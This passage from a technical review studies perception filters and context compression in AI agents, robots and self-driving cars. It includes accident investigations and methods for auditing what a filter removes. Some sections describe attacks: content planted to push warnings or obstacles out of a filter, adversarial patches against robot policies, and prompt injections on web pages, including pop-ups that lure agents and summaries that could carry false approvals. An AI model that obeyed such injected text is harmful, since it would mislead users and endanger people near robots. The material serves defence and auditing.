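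Token compression also keeps a fixed number of items, so promoting a useless patch pushes out a useful one. Many separate filters can return any number of items, so promoting a useless one only adds clutter, but filters with a limit have the same weakness as token compression. For example, the prompt that Liao and colleagues used for precise pushing allows at most four objects. An attacker could try to get an obstacle dropped from the list by adding objects that look more relevant, without touching the obstacle.

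Rerankers, which score passages against a query and pass on the best few, have the same weakness. If a reranker keeps five passages out of twenty, an attacker who can supply five that outscore the genuine ones can displace them all. Prompt compressors, which shorten text before another model reads it, are also exposed if they judge words or sentences by how relevant or informative they seem. An attacker can write text that scores well, or surround a warning with text that makes the warning look redundant. These attacks follow from how the tools select what to keep, but the failure rates measured on images don't indicate how often they would work on text.

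A summarizer adds another risk because it rewrites what it reads. An instruction planted on a web page arrives as part of that page, but once summarized, it may look like part of the agent's own record. Agents' summaries have already contained false approvals by accident, so an attacker could plausibly try to cause one deliberately.

The finding most likely to carry over is that testing the acting model with complete input can miss failures that the filter causes.

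### How much researchers have tested on robots

The three compression studies scored answers to questions about still images, and no robot acted on the results. Research on attacking robots has mostly targeted the policy itself, using a patch, which is a printed pattern that the attacker places in the camera's view. These experiments show how an object in the scene can affect a model's perception, but they don't measure how often attacks on a separate filter succeed.

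In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Sakuma and Zhang, 2025), an adversarial patch disrupts the match between the image and the instruction, and the robot repeatedly takes wrong actions until the task fails. Many filters also match text to images, for example to find "the spoon", so they may be vulnerable to similar patches.

The attacker may not need a copy of the robot's policy. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes patches that researchers optimized using only the vision-language model from which a robot policy was developed. The patches cut task success for OpenVLA and UniVLA well below the level seen with a random patch. A filter built on a public vision-language model could inherit weaknesses in the same way. *DRIFT* (2026) assumes more access. The attacker has the policy's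 weights while designing the patch, but afterwards only needs to place one patch in view.

Some patches produce effects that resemble filter errors. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that one known attack creates robot-like features at the patch's location, as if a second robot were in the scene. In a filter, this would be a false inclusion. Another attack suppresses the policy's view of the real robot, which would be an omission if a filter did it. The closest work to an attack on selection is *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), whose patch exploits the attention that links a policy's actions to parts of the image. That attention is inside the policy, and no separate model decides what the policy may see.

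Robot policies are beginning to use token pruning, which would give ranking attacks a target. *DTP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prunes distracting tokens to improve a VLA's task success. *ActPrune* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.61 times with almost no loss of success, in two simulators and on four real-robot tasks. ActPrune chooses patches before the vision encoder runs, based partly on the robot's previous action, so an attack that only changes the encoder's attention would not directly control its choice. An attacker might instead place a hazard away from the arm's expected path, where ActPrune is more likely to prune it.

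### Choosing by origin instead of relevance

If a web filter keeps whatever looks relevant, an attacker can get text through it by making that text look relevant. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Prismata*) built a filter for web agents that relies mainly on who wrote each part of a page and what the user's task requires. It addresses prompt injections on honest websites, such as those in product reviews or advertisements.

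A web page is a tree of nested elements. A review section contains reviews, for instance, and each review contains text and perhaps a "Reply" button. Prismata processes this tree in four steps:

1. For each button, link or form field, a language model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model receives only the task, the element and the chain of elements that contain it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page cannot affect the decision.
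2. Another process labels the origin of each element, working from the top of the tree down. The possible origins are the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, and an outside source such as an advertiser. The model labels a container before it sees the contents. If a heading such as "Reviews" identifies user content, everything inside gets that label and the model reads no further.
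3. A third model reads only the user's task and decides which origins the task needs. Cancelling a subscription should not require reviews, so the system can remove all of them.
4. Ordinary program code removes the excluded content, makes some of the rest read-only, and rejects any action that the labels do not permit.

When steps 1 and 2 give an element different permissions, the stricter one applies. An attacker who wants the agent to press a forbidden button therefore has to get both steps to allow it.

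At least one of these two decisions is guaranteed to involve no attacker text, unless the text is in the chain leading to the button and no structural cue, such as a heading, precedes it. To estimate how often this exception occurs, the researchers used language models to label 5,664 real pages. They found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, of which 1,086 contained something an agent could click or fill in. No cue preceded 94 of those, and 15 remain after excluding links that are harmless by convention.

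Villa and colleagues put this remaining risk at about 0.1% of all the untrusted content, or 0.017% without the links. But the 94 cases are 8.7% of the cases where untrusted content surrounds a control. Attackers also choose where to post, so one badly structured comment form on a popular site could be enough for an attack.

The guarantee also requires that the site keep attackers from running their own scripts and that the agent act only through a fixed set of commands. Prismata covers text but not images. It cannot stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as a fake review that persuades a shopping agent to buy the wrong product. A filtering decision made without attacker text can also be wrong. On 20 pages labeled by an expert, one model, GPT-5.4-nano, kept only 82.7% of the elements that the expert's labels would have kept. Not all of the missing elements mattered to the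 task, but this is one of the few direct measurements of what a security filter removes by mistake.

In the main test, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini attempted WebArena tasks while encountering pop-ups designed to lure it to a malicious site. Prismata lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised task success under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without an attack, Prismata lowered task success from 29.9% to 26.6%, or by about one-ninth.

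The researchers also tried adaptive versions of the three pop-up attacks on 20 tasks each, and none succeeded. With 20 tasks, a true success rate of up to about 14% per attack could still produce that result. In a matched set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised model costs from $1.11 to $1.62, even with caching. The time spent on model requests grew to about two and a half times as much, though some requests run in parallel.

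Robots have no direct equivalent of this method because a camera image does not show who put a sign or a box on the table, whereas a page's structure often shows who supplied a piece of text.

### Whether a filter makes an agent safer against attack

The case for filtering is that content the agent never receives cannot mislead it. Prismata's results support this, as do those of Kerboua and colleagues, whose filter cut attack success to about 1%, although their attacks were not optimized against it. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit inside a vision-language model. Pruning the visual tokens that matched the text least well raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on harmful requests from 20.4% to 33.7%, while pruning the best-matched tokens destroyed the model's resistance. With the FastV pruning method, refusals rose on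 one test and fell from 19% to zero on another, so the benefit depends on which tokens the filter removes.

The argument against the filter is that it adds another component to attack, and the compression studies show that an attacker can exploit it while the model behind it still works. These studies mostly cover failures that compression adds, but compression may also block some attacks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report enough results to compare the two effects. Besides CAA, they tested ordinary attacks designed against the uncompressed model. On one set of questions, such an attack reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy to 20.5% without compression but only to 32.7% with it.

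An attacker can choose whichever of the two attacks works better on a given system. Under the more damaging one in each of the nine combinations of model and question set tested with FastV, accuracy averaged about 25% without compression and 23% with it, so compression hardly changed how much damage a fully informed attacker could do in this comparison. The main new danger was that the attack could stay hidden until someone switched compression on.

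Separate filters need the same comparison. Researchers would have to give an attacker equal time and knowledge against the agent with and without its filter, let the attacker optimize against each version, and compare the strongest attack on each. For robots, they would also have to place real objects in the scene and count collisions as well as failed tasks.

Such a test must also measure omissions, because the attack success rates in both web studies would not include cases where an attacker gets a filter to delete a price warning or a "do not ship" note.

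## Closed-loop tests and accident investigations of modular driving systems

Self-driving cars have long divided work much as a filter and a downstream policy do. Perception modules turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a short list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. A prediction module adds each object's likely path. The planner uses this list to decide how to steer and brake. After a serious crash, public agencies investigate, and investigators can use the car's records to see what was on the list at each moment.

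In the accidents below, detectors, trackers and fixed rules, rather than a language model, reduced the scene to a list, and investigators established what the cars did when the list was wrong. These cases can't show how often a language model would produce a wrong list. They also give no miss rate, because investigators start from harmful events and don't count the times the system worked. Closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what it observes next, provide counts of traffic violations and collisions, mostly from simulation.

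### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph. The system tracked her in some form from then on.

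Three rules determined what information about her reached the planner. The system gave most objects a likely goal based on their class, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would keep moving along that lane. It gave no goal to objects of unknown class, labeled "other", and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system predicted its path without using its earlier positions.

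| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
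| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but until the last 1.5 seconds every prediction placed her outside the car's path. The system discarded the record of her movement each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough for the system to build a new record, it applied its rule for vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

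The sensors therefore detected her, and the error arose in what the system passed on. In the terms used for filters, the system made an omission each time it changed her class, because it removed her past positions, and the path it predicted was a distortion.

The wrong predictions used up the time in which the car could have stopped normally. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 243 feet (74 meters) from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance takes an average deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², far below the system's limit of 7 m/s². The recorded speeds imply that about 48 meters remained at 2.5 seconds. Because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, the car needed about 42 meters to stop, not counting any delay in the brakes. At 1.5 seconds, only about 28 meters remained.

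At that point the system planned to steer around the woman, whom it now labeled "other" and predicted would stand still. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far into the lane for this to work, and the system classified the situation as an emergency. Another rule then suppressed braking for one second to give the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary maneuvers.

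Uber had thus reduced the harm from false inclusions, but it also delayed the car's response whenever the hazard was real. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped in about 21 of the 22 meters that remained when the suppression began. Brakes take time to respond, so a much slower impact would have been more likely than a complete stop.

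When the second ended, the system determined that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. It was designed in that case to sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably optimistic, but they suggest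 how much a second system that perceived the road independently might have helped.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a cell phone as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The faulty object list was therefore only part of the explanation. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times without revealing the danger these rules posed to a person crossing outside a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changes.

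### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports. Because Cruise commissioned both reports, their judgments deserve some caution. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

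Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Koopman's timeline, however, shows that the car tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute but dropped the track 2.0 seconds before it hit her, about 0.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her. After that it classified her correctly only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before impact.

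Even earlier, at 4.8 seconds, the paths the car predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the system did not account for that possibility. It had detected both road users but had no way to treat a likely crash in the next lane as a hazard to the car itself.

The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, without a reliable pedestrian track. It could do this because another part of the system had detected occupied space ahead and assumed it might be a vulnerable road user. This cruder signal was still available after the system lost the pedestrian label, but it came too late to prevent the collision.

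The system then had to classify the collision. It relied on the object tracks from just before impact, and the car's own body was blocking much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. The system concluded that something had hit the side of the car, but the car's left front wheel had run over her 0.23 seconds after the first contact, and she was now underneath.

Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of another crash. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car began to pull over, partly because of a map error, and reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath it.

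After losing the track, the system produced a false description of the collision, and the car followed the procedure that fit that description. Exponent found no hardware or software fault. The design was dangerous in a situation its developers had not prepared it for, and a test that only checked whether each module followed its specification could have missed the danger.

Other sensors still picked up evidence of the mistake. The pedestrian's lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The system briefly detected them after the collision but did not classify or track them. Two seconds after the car began moving again, one wheel spun because her body was resisting it. The system later registered the wheel spin as a fault in its ability to drive and slowed to a stop, still without recognizing that anyone was trapped. If it had not registered the fault, the car might have dragged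 her up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that the car should have stayed still until a remote employee approved any movement, because it had probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of them. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. A language model that summarized the same event as "side impact" could mislead a planner in the same way. A planner that also received "pedestrian last seen directly ahead, now missing" would have a reason to wait.

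### Recalls of Waymo's driving software

Recalls show errors that recur across a fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, writes the recall reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. These reports contain much less detail than an accident investigation.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles and lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object "or" how it responded, and gives no further cause. Some of these cars may have detected a chain and driven into it anyway, so the filing is weak evidence about perception errors.

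NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a more definite recognition error. Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognize signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane. Waymo attributes the May events to a failure to recognize the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. The second cause would be an error of relevance, in which the system gives a danger too little weight even if it has perceived it.

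Twelve of these 13 events happened on just two days. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so more cars on the road don't provide an independent check.

Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The last change is useful because the car can respond before it has confirmed the zone. All the affected cars had the update by June 29, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and it has not published enough to show whether they had the same cause as those in the spring.

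A second recall from November 2026 concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The published description doesn't establish whether the system stopped following the officer's signal once the officer was out of view, but if it did, the error would resemble the lost track in San Francisco.

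In another recall, the car perceived the important object but acted on a wrong prediction. Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. While waiting, the system sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it. The existing rule caused this only after an August 2025 update changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.

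A change in one module can therefore make an unchanged rule in another module dangerous. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behavior, and it updated the affected cars in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

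Better perception would not have prevented every recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but kept going. The part of the system that chose the response had received the right information but chose the wrong response. An investigator who saw only the car in the water might easily have blamed the sensors.

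### When fooling a detector changes what the car does

Accident investigations trace harm back to an error, while closed-loop tests can start from an error and count how often it leads to harm. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran such tests in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, using stop signs with printed patterns that prevent an object detector from recognizing them. Earlier studies had mostly measured how many video frames the detector got wrong, without testing whether a car would fail to stop.

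The researchers printed full-size signs with the published patterns and filmed them from the road at distances between 45 and 4 meters. For each distance range, they measured how often a detector missed the sign. They then ran a simulated car and removed the sign from its detector's output at the same rates. The rest of the system was a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting.

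Across five combinations of attack and detector, the attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames. In the settings where the car stopped reliably for ordinary signs, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line.

The tracker was one reason. It starts a track when the detector finds an object in H consecutive frames and deletes the track only after the object has been missing for R consecutive frames. In Apollo's settings, H is 4 and R is 6, so a sign that disappears for two frames and then returns stays on the planner's list.

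The other reason was distance. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 meters to stop, so the attack has to keep the sign off the tracker's list until the car is closer than that. One attack on the detector YOLOv3 hid the sign well when the car was far away, but between 15 and 20 meters the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was tracking the sign in time for the car to brake.

Average attack success can also overstate an attack's effect. The highest figure, 71.2%, is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector, YOLOv2, could not find even an ordinary sign. Scored the same way, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign in 66.4% of frames. The attack added only about five percentage points, and some of the frames it affected were taken too close to the sign to matter.

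Wang and colleagues then designed attacks for the range that matters, from where the detector can first find the sign to where the car must brake. They also trained the patterns on the mix of sign sizes that an approaching camera would record. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks.

| Detector and speed | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical range | Runs with a violation |
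|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 80% |

The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in fewer frames overall (62.3%) than the original attack on YOLOv2 (71.2%), but it caused violations in eight of ten runs, while the original caused none. The timing of the misses made the difference. A filter's miss rate can be misleading in the same way if it gives equal weight to missing a hazard the robot can still avoid and missing one it can't.

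The system's protection against the original attacks also depended on its brakes and tracker. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Gentler braking raises the stopping distance at that speed from about 20 to about 36 meters, so the car must react while the sign is still small in the image. The redesigned attack caused violations in at least 90% of runs across all the tracker and braking settings tested.

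Attacks that hid pedestrians caused simulated collisions even without the redesign. With a patterned T-shirt from an earlier study, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average. With YOLOv3, the rate rose from 0% at 25 mph to 50% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. The redesigned shirt raised the overall average to about 82%. The finding that fooling a detector often has no effect on the car therefore applies to the published stop-sign attacks under particular conditions, and doesn't show that driving systems tolerate detector errors in general.

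Ten runs per setting are also too few to rule out occasional failures, since a system with a true violation rate of up to about 26% could still complete ten runs without a violation. The detectors are old, and the tested system used only a camera, while the cars in the Uber and Cruise collisions also had lidar.

### Brief errors and persistent ones

A tracker tolerates errors well when they are brief and independent of one another. If a detector independently misses an object in each frame with probability p, the chance that it misses the object in all of the next R frames is pᴿ. With R = 6, this chance is about one in a million for a miss rate of 10%, 4.7% for a miss rate of 60%, and 89% for a miss rate of 98%. A longer memory, such as R = 40, helps with moderate miss rates. It reduces the chance to practically zero at a 60% miss rate, but only to 45% at a 98% miss rate.

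Tolerating more missed frames doesn't help the tracker when every miss has the same lasting cause. If the light makes a sign unreadable from start to finish in 60% of approaches, the chance of losing the sign is 60% however many missed frames the tracker tolerates. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues removed detections at random within each distance range, which made the misses independent. On a real road, misses probably come in runs, so the tracker may compensate for fewer errors than it did in the simulations.

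A later module can also turn brief errors into a persistent one. Uber's system changed its classification of the woman in Tempe several times within seconds. Each time, it started again without her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. A system that kept those positions might have averaged out the mistakes. In the stop-sign tests, by contrast, the tracker kept track of an object through short gaps in detection.

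The Cruise car's second mistake, by contrast, persisted because the system classified the collision once and acted on the result almost immediately, without waiting for evidence that could correct it. A short delay before an action that could cause further harm would have left time for input from the side camera and the remote staff. But a delay is safer only if the car is safe while it waits, and in Tempe a delay made the outcome worse because it postponed braking.

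A driving system could also have a vision-language model name the critical objects for the planner. The likely effects of its errors have to be inferred from these cases and from the robot filters. Such a model would answer less often than a detector, and each answer would apply until the next one. GPT-4o took 1.76 seconds per query in Liao and colleagues' controller tests, and a car at 44 mph travels about 35 meters in that time. At 20 camera frames per second, one wrong answer would cover about 35 frames, nearly six times the gap that Apollo's tracker tolerates. A faster model would shorten the time between answers, but one omission could still last longer than a detector's typical lapse.

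Querying the model again would help only if its next answer had a fair chance of being different. A model that leaves out a person pushing a bicycle because the road has no crosswalk will probably do so again a moment later, since the scene has hardly changed. Every car running the same model may also make the same error at the same place, as Waymo's cars did at the closed lanes.

The model's position relative to the tracker also matters. If the tracker comes first, it may follow a person perfectly, but the planner won't react if the model leaves that person off the critical list. If the tracker comes after the model, it can bridge a short gap but can't recover an object the model never names. A safer arrangement would use the model's list to give some objects extra attention and keep everything else in the planner's input as occupied space. The Cruise car braked because of an occupied-space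 signal after it had lost the pedestrian's track, and the planner in the tests by Liao and colleagues similarly kept pruned objects as obstacles.

Researchers could test this arrangement by replaying the same simulated drives with the full object list, with only the objects the model names, and with the unnamed objects kept as occupied space. They would need to include hazards that the model omits for several seconds at a time, because trackers already handle random single-frame omissions well.

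## How a perception filter can be audited

Investigators can often reconstruct what a driving system withheld from its planner, but only after a crash. An auditor looks for the same errors earlier, and can check the filter's selections against correct ones, compare the policy's actions with and without the filter, or estimate how often the filter misses something. Operators can also keep checking once the system is in use. These checks need different information and miss different errors, so a filter can do well on one and badly on another.

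### Whether the filter keeps what matters

The simplest audit compares what the filter keeps with a list of relevant items that people have prepared. Suppose the kitchen robot works at 100 tables. Each has a spoon, a towel and the robot's gripper in view, and five also have a wine glass in the arm's way. If the filter keeps every spoon, towel and gripper but removes all five glasses, it has kept 300 of 305 relevant items, or 98.4%, but its miss rate for glasses is 100%.

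A mask can score high on overlap even when it misses an entire object. If the towel covers 20,000 pixels, the gripper 15,000, the spoon 3,000 and the glass 2,000, a mask that lacks only the glass still overlaps the correct mask by 95%.

Object detectors for cars have the same problem. *EPSM* (2025) points out that a detector with high precision and recall can still make errors that lead to severe accidents. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. Given a map and a list of objects, it outputs the probability that the car will be at each spot at each moment over roughly the next four seconds. The metric, PKL, runs this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected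 ones, then adds up the differences:

PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | true objects) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected objects) )

x_{t+Δ} is the car's position Δ seconds from now. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions match and grows when the second gives little probability to places that are likely under the first. In the blocked-path example, a planner that sees the obstacle might give the detour a probability of 0.9 and the direct path 0.1. If the filter hides the obstacle and these probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the filter hides a chair behind the robot, the plan stays the same and the divergence is 0.

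When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes, PKL rose most when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while a standard benchmark score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), hardly changed. They also ranked objects by importance by deleting each one in turn, and the most important object was not always the closest. An auditor could use such a ranking to decide which objects a filter must never drop. In a survey on 75 scenes where PKL and NDS differed on which errors were more dangerous, 79% of 730 responses matched PKL, although the researchers doubt that every respondent understood the task.

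A large change in the plan can be less dangerous than a small one. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a car that takes a wide but harmless detour around a phantom cone, while a slight swerve elsewhere takes it into a real one. Their metric therefore uses the utilities that the planner assigns to its options. In one example, a car can drive straight on or brake hard. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10, braking has −5, and driving on safely has 0. The cone is actually off to one side, so driving on is better by 5, but if perception places the cone in the car's path, braking appears better by 5. Only the part of a perception error that shifts this comparison counts as planning-critical. Misplacing the cone by half a meter within the clear area beside the car would not count, because the comparison would stay the same.

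This method needs a planner with explicit utilities, which a vision-language-action model doesn't have. Its results also depend on the planner's utilities. If the planner assigns no penalty to breaking a glass, the audit will treat hiding a glass as harmless.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid the need for a planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake for each missed object. For a stationary object at distance R, a car with speed v and reaction time t must brake at

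a = v² / (2(R − vt))

A car moving at 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.9 m/s² to stop before a missed object 20 meters ahead, and at 7.1 m/s² if the object is 10 meters ahead. A separate score adds up the speed a car would lose by braking for an object that isn't there. On two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error, so an average over all errors mostly reflects errors of little consequence. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to choose cases for further study, not to replace closed-loop tests.

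Evidence on whether such metrics predict crashes is mixed. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, installed 16 detectors in the same simulated car and compared several scores with the number of collisions:

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted toward near objects | 0.955 |
| NDS | 0.907 |
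| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.653 |

The scores based on the plan did worst, perhaps for the reason Li and Yang give. The study used only one planner and did not test PKL itself. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the best score checks whether the detected box covers the side of the object that faces the car and is not too far away. Its correlation with simulated collision rates was 0.925, compared with 0.699 for average precision. Both studies suggest that an auditor should give more weight to nearby hazards, whether or not the audit also compares plans.

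The choice of metric matters most when comparing good systems. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that PKL and average precision ranked detectors similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among the best detectors. These correlations compare whole detectors, so they don't show that either metric would expose one rare omission.

All these scores except the survey depend on a correct list of objects, which people must put considerable effort into preparing. If the list leaves out obstacles that never move, as the automatic labels in PEEK did, a filter can hide them and still get a perfect score. Scoring only the first frame would miss a stale filter, and comparing only object names would miss a distortion that puts an object in the wrong place.

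### Whether the filter changed the action

A paired test can find a harmful omission without a prepared list. The auditor saves the state of the scene and runs the same policy on the full observation and on the filtered one. Many policies act partly at random, so the auditor repeats each run and measures how much the full-observation runs vary among themselves. If the filtered runs differ from the full-observation runs by more than that, the auditor restores the removed items one at a time to find which ones caused the difference.

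For the kitchen robot, invented results might look like this:

| Image given to the policy | Average distance from the path planned with the full image |
|---|---|
| Full image, repeated | 3 mm |
| Filtered image | 41 mm |
| Filtered image with fork restored | 40 mm |
| Filtered image with spatula restored | 42 mm |
| Filtered image with wine glass restored | 5 mm |

Restoring the glass brings the path almost all the way back, so hiding the glass caused most of the change.

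Restoring removed items one at a time can miss objects that matter only in combination. Two boxes may together block a gap even though the arm could get past either one alone. Trying every combination of ten removed items would take 1,024 tests. An auditor can also start from the full image and remove one item at a time, which takes far fewer tests. In the example, removing either box opens the gap and changes the path.

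The sensitivity probe of Hancock and colleagues makes a similar comparison but treats a strong reaction to a blurred object as a reason to erase it. In an audit, the same reaction would be a reason to check first whether GPT-4o was right to call the object irrelevant. The probe measures only how far the gripper moves, so it would overlook an object that makes the robot tilt a cup or loosen its grip. The researchers first calculated a threshold of about 5 millimeters from 60 recorded scenes, then lowered it to 2 millimeters after a few trials in their own kitchen. An auditor would probably have to reset it for each workplace.

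To determine whether a filter did harm, the auditor has to let the agent continue both with and without the filter and compare what happens. A changed action alone doesn't prove harm, since builders use filters to stop distractors from changing the action. The comparison is easiest with software agents, because a program can restore the same state many times.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents that use simulated apps behave when their own summaries replace their full history. The researchers first sampled 24 possible next actions at each decision point and measured how far the choices differed from those made with the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.233 when the agent read an updated summary, and 0.149 when it read the older summary followed by the recent steps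 word for word. The researchers then let the agent continue from 590 points where a summary had replaced its history. Summaries caused about 11 more blocked or failed first actions per 100 than the unsummarized history did.

A follow-up by the same group, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), continued each run to its end, nine times with the summary and nine times without. For each summary c at state ξ, the researchers calculated the loss in expected reward:

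H(ξ, c) = Q(ξ, full history) − Q(ξ, c)

Q is the average final reward from a given point on if there is no further summarizing. The total reward an agent loses to summarizing provably equals the expected sum of the losses from individual summaries over a run, so an auditor can trace a drop in task success to particular summaries.

Of 197 summaries, 47 lowered the agent's chance of success, but only 11 lowered it by more than 50 percentage points. With nine runs per condition, one extra failure changes the estimate by 11 points, so some of the smaller drops are probably chance. Twenty-seven of the 47 came from runs that had originally succeeded, so an audit that examined only failed runs would have missed them. The study measured success and number of steps, but not whether the agent still obeyed restrictions.

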